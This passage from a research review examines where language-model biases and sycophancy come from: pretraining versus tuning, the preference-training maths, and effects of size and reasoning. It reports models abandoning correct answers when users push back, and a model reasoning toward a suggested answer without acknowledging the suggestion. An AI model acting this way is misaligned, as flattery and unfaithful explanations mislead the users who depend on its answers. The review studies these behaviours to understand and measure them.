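Tuning can also create a bias in the opposite direction to the human one. In OLMo, it moved the score for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, which is further from zero and therefore a larger bias.

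To find out whether such differences come from pretraining or from the tuning data, researchers in the later study tuned both OLMo and T5 on OLMo's instruction dataset and on the one made for T5, three times for each combination. They measured 32 biases in every model and compared the profiles. On average, two profiles were 11% closer if the models shared a base than if they did not, but only 4% closer if they shared tuning data. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern.

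Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning brings them out. Their comparison supports a larger role for the base model than for the choice between two instruction datasets, but it doesn't show that tuning matters little. The base OLMo model scored zero on two of the three biases in the table, and tuning changed both scores. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which the researchers count as part of pretraining. The bias profiles were also not very stable. Scores averaged over three newly tuned models correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own tuned versions, so they shared about a quarter to a third of the variation.

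### Where agreement with the asker comes from

Preference training is the usual suspect for sycophancy. In this stage, people or other models compare replies, and the developer trains the model towards the replies that earn a higher reward. The standard mathematical account multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. If there are only two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, then

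log-odds of agreeing after training = log-odds before + (r_agree − r_disagree)/β

If the reward for agreeing is higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, training adds 2 to the log-odds, and the probability of agreeing rises from 0.10 to 0.45. This offset is the same for every question only if the difference in reward is also the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, in general, sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward replies. It also reports that measured differences in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

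Pretraining also matters under the formula, which multiplies a probability assigned by the base model. If the base model assigns agreement a probability of one in a million, an increase of 2 in log-odds still leaves agreement very unlikely.

Rewards may not be the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored datasets from the supervised stage of tuning and the later preference stage for sycophancy. Two sets of maths problems from the supervised stage scored about 0.07, while one of the preference sets scored 0.024. Maths problems offer few chances to flatter, so the score may partly measure writing style. The paper warns of a similar problem in its comparison of replies written by people and by models.

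Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through each available stage of tuning. Like De Marez and colleagues, they measured the model's initial margin on each question separately from the suggestion's effect. They varied who made the suggestion, from a professor to someone who says they are almost always wrong. A control prompt only mentioned that the option was on the list.

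Every base model already deferred to suggestions placed before the question, and ranked the sources in the same order as the tuned models trained from it. This deference therefore comes from pretraining, whose texts contain many people quoting experts. A model can rank the sources correctly and still give them the wrong weight. According to the testimony benchmark, a suggestion from someone who is nearly always wrong should lower the model's confidence in the suggested answer.

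The base models, however, largely kept their answers when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every tuned version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even among answers held equally firmly. When the user also named another option, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

A constant shift in log-odds toward the user's view would first change the answers the model is least confident in, and so would treating that view as evidence. The pattern is closer to a politeness account in which the response repeats the user's view with a fixed probability.

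These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. As Yao and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that preference training neither added to nor removed the tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues (2026) reported that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers when challenged, which still conflicts with the new finding. Some of the conflict may arise because studies use different ways of putting a base model into a conversation.

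### Size and tuning together

How tuning changes a model's response to suggested answers depends on the model's size. De Marez and colleagues divide the gap between two models' margins under pressure into two parts, the difference in their neutral margins and the difference in how far the pressure moves them. For example, suppose a suggestion lowers a base model's margin in favor of the true answer from 2 to −1, and the tuned version's from 5 to 1.5. The tuned version's margin under pressure is 2.5 higher. Its larger neutral margin adds 3, and its larger shift subtracts 0.5.

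Across the 56 models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, tuning helped mainly by enlarging the neutral margin. Large tuned models were usually more robust than their base versions, but small ones could be less robust. Larger models changed their answers less often. In base models, this was because the margins widened with size, even though pressure moved the larger models slightly more. In tuned models, the margins grew faster and pressure moved the larger models less, so the bias itself also shrank.

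### Consistency over rewordings and conversations

Larger models show less random variation as well as less bias, but some variation remains. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, using 250 question orders and 100 sets of paraphrases. Larger models answered the same question more consistently, but those with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3.

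The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that personality scores became more reliable as Flan-PaLM models got larger. But Schwager and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with size in two model families and rose in two others.

Part of the improvement may arise because larger models give answers closer to the ends of the scale. They described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, with averages outside the usual human range. An answer near 5 has little room to vary upwards, so its standard deviation can shrink even if the underlying disturbance stays the same. Tosato and colleagues mention this possibility.

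When earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt, models with fewer than 50 billion parameters became much less consistent, while the four larger models became more consistent. The larger models may have based later answers on the earlier ones in the prompt, which a model could do without any settled view of its own. Rewording the questions made the large models' answers more variable than reordering alone did.

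### Does reasoning remove a bias or justify it?

Reasoning before answering often reduces a bias's effect on the answers, as it did for option letters in most of Li and colleagues' tests and for arithmetic in the Tulu model. The bias may still shift the log-odds as much as before, because reasoning, like tuning, can make a model surer of its answer, so that the same shift changes fewer answers. A model can also reason its way to a suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion, as GPT-3.5 did in Miles Turpin and colleagues' experiments.

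A researcher could test whether a suggestion in the prompt biases the answer by changing the model's written reasoning. They would save the reasoning that the model writes with and without the suggestion, then insert each piece into both prompts and read the final answer. If the answer follows the reasoning whichever prompt it appears in, the suggestion acted by changing the reasoning. If the answer follows the prompt instead, the reasoning didn't affect it. Biased reasoning can still be a justification for an answer chosen earlier, so the researcher should also check whether the answer probabilities before the reasoning starts predict the answer it reaches.

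Reasoning also generally increased the variation between runs in Tosato and colleagues' comparison, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the GPT-OSS and most Qwen3 models, it also lowered *perplexity*, which they define as 1 divided by the probability of the response, so the models gave less consistent answers with greater certainty. This makes sense if each piece of reasoning settles on one answer. A model might answer 4 in 60 runs and 3 in 40, and give its final token a probability of 0.99 every time. The final probability then measures whether the model copies its own conclusion correctly, and the uncertainty shows up only across runs.

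Taking a majority vote over several reasoning runs hides this variation. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that voting and direct answers gave the most repeatable scores in text classification, while a method that searches through branching lines of reasoning gave the least repeatable. But voting also exaggerates whatever answer single runs favour, so it can enlarge the effect of a change in the prompt. If each run has a 0.7 probability of being correct, a majority of eleven runs has a 0.92 probability. If a suggestion in the prompt lowers the probability for each run to 0.4, the probability for the majority falls to 0.25.

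### What closed models leave unmeasured

Many commercial models return text without token probabilities, and their developers seldom release the base versions. Researchers can still count changed answers or ask the models for percentages, as Jhang and Potash did with recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But researchers can't compare such a model before and after a stage of training, so they can't tell whether preference training strengthened or weakened a particular bias.

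Repeated sampling can replace the missing probabilities only when the model is uncertain about a claim. Suppose a model's log-odds for the correct answer fall from 8 to 5 when the user disagrees. The chance of a wrong answer rises from about 0.03% to 0.7%, so 100 samples will usually contain no wrong answers without the disagreement and one or none with it. A hundred identical answers show only that the log-odds are probably above 3.5. When a model is this confident, outsiders can't tell whether it ignores the user or shifts toward the user's view by too little to change its answer. They also can't check whether the offset stays the same as confidence rises. They have the same problem when a developer reports only a lower rate of sycophantic answers.

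### Stability that training created

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* applied the same training to five models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, to check that its reduction in sycophancy did not depend on one of them. A reduction in all five would show that the method works widely, but not whether the steadier answers came from an unbiased credence that the models already had before training.

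Suppose a model reports 0.80 confidence in a claim under a plain prompt and 0.40 after the user disagrees, but after training it reports 0.75 in both cases. Training may have made the scores equal by removing a distortion from the reports, by giving the model a view it did not have before, or by teaching it to skip sentences that begin "I think".

Training can improve the statistics that researchers use as evidence of a stable trait. Lin describes how a model trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every socially desirable statement in a questionnaire. Its answers then vary less and correlate more, which raises measures of internal consistency even though the questionnaire no longer distinguishes one trait from another.

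A version of the data exchange could test whether training a model to ignore suggestions uncovers something the model already had or creates something new. Researchers would train several copies of a model this way, each on different data about, say, geography, and then test them all on films. If the copies agreed on the film claims, and their scores matched what the original model's answers to other kinds of prompt predicted, the training probably drew on something the original model already had. If each copy gave stable scores that differed from the other copies' scores, the training created the stability. Even then, the result might be a real credence, since Hofweber and colleagues argue that training after pretraining can give a model beliefs. But the credence would belong to the trained copy, and the original model's shifting answers would not have been measurements of it.
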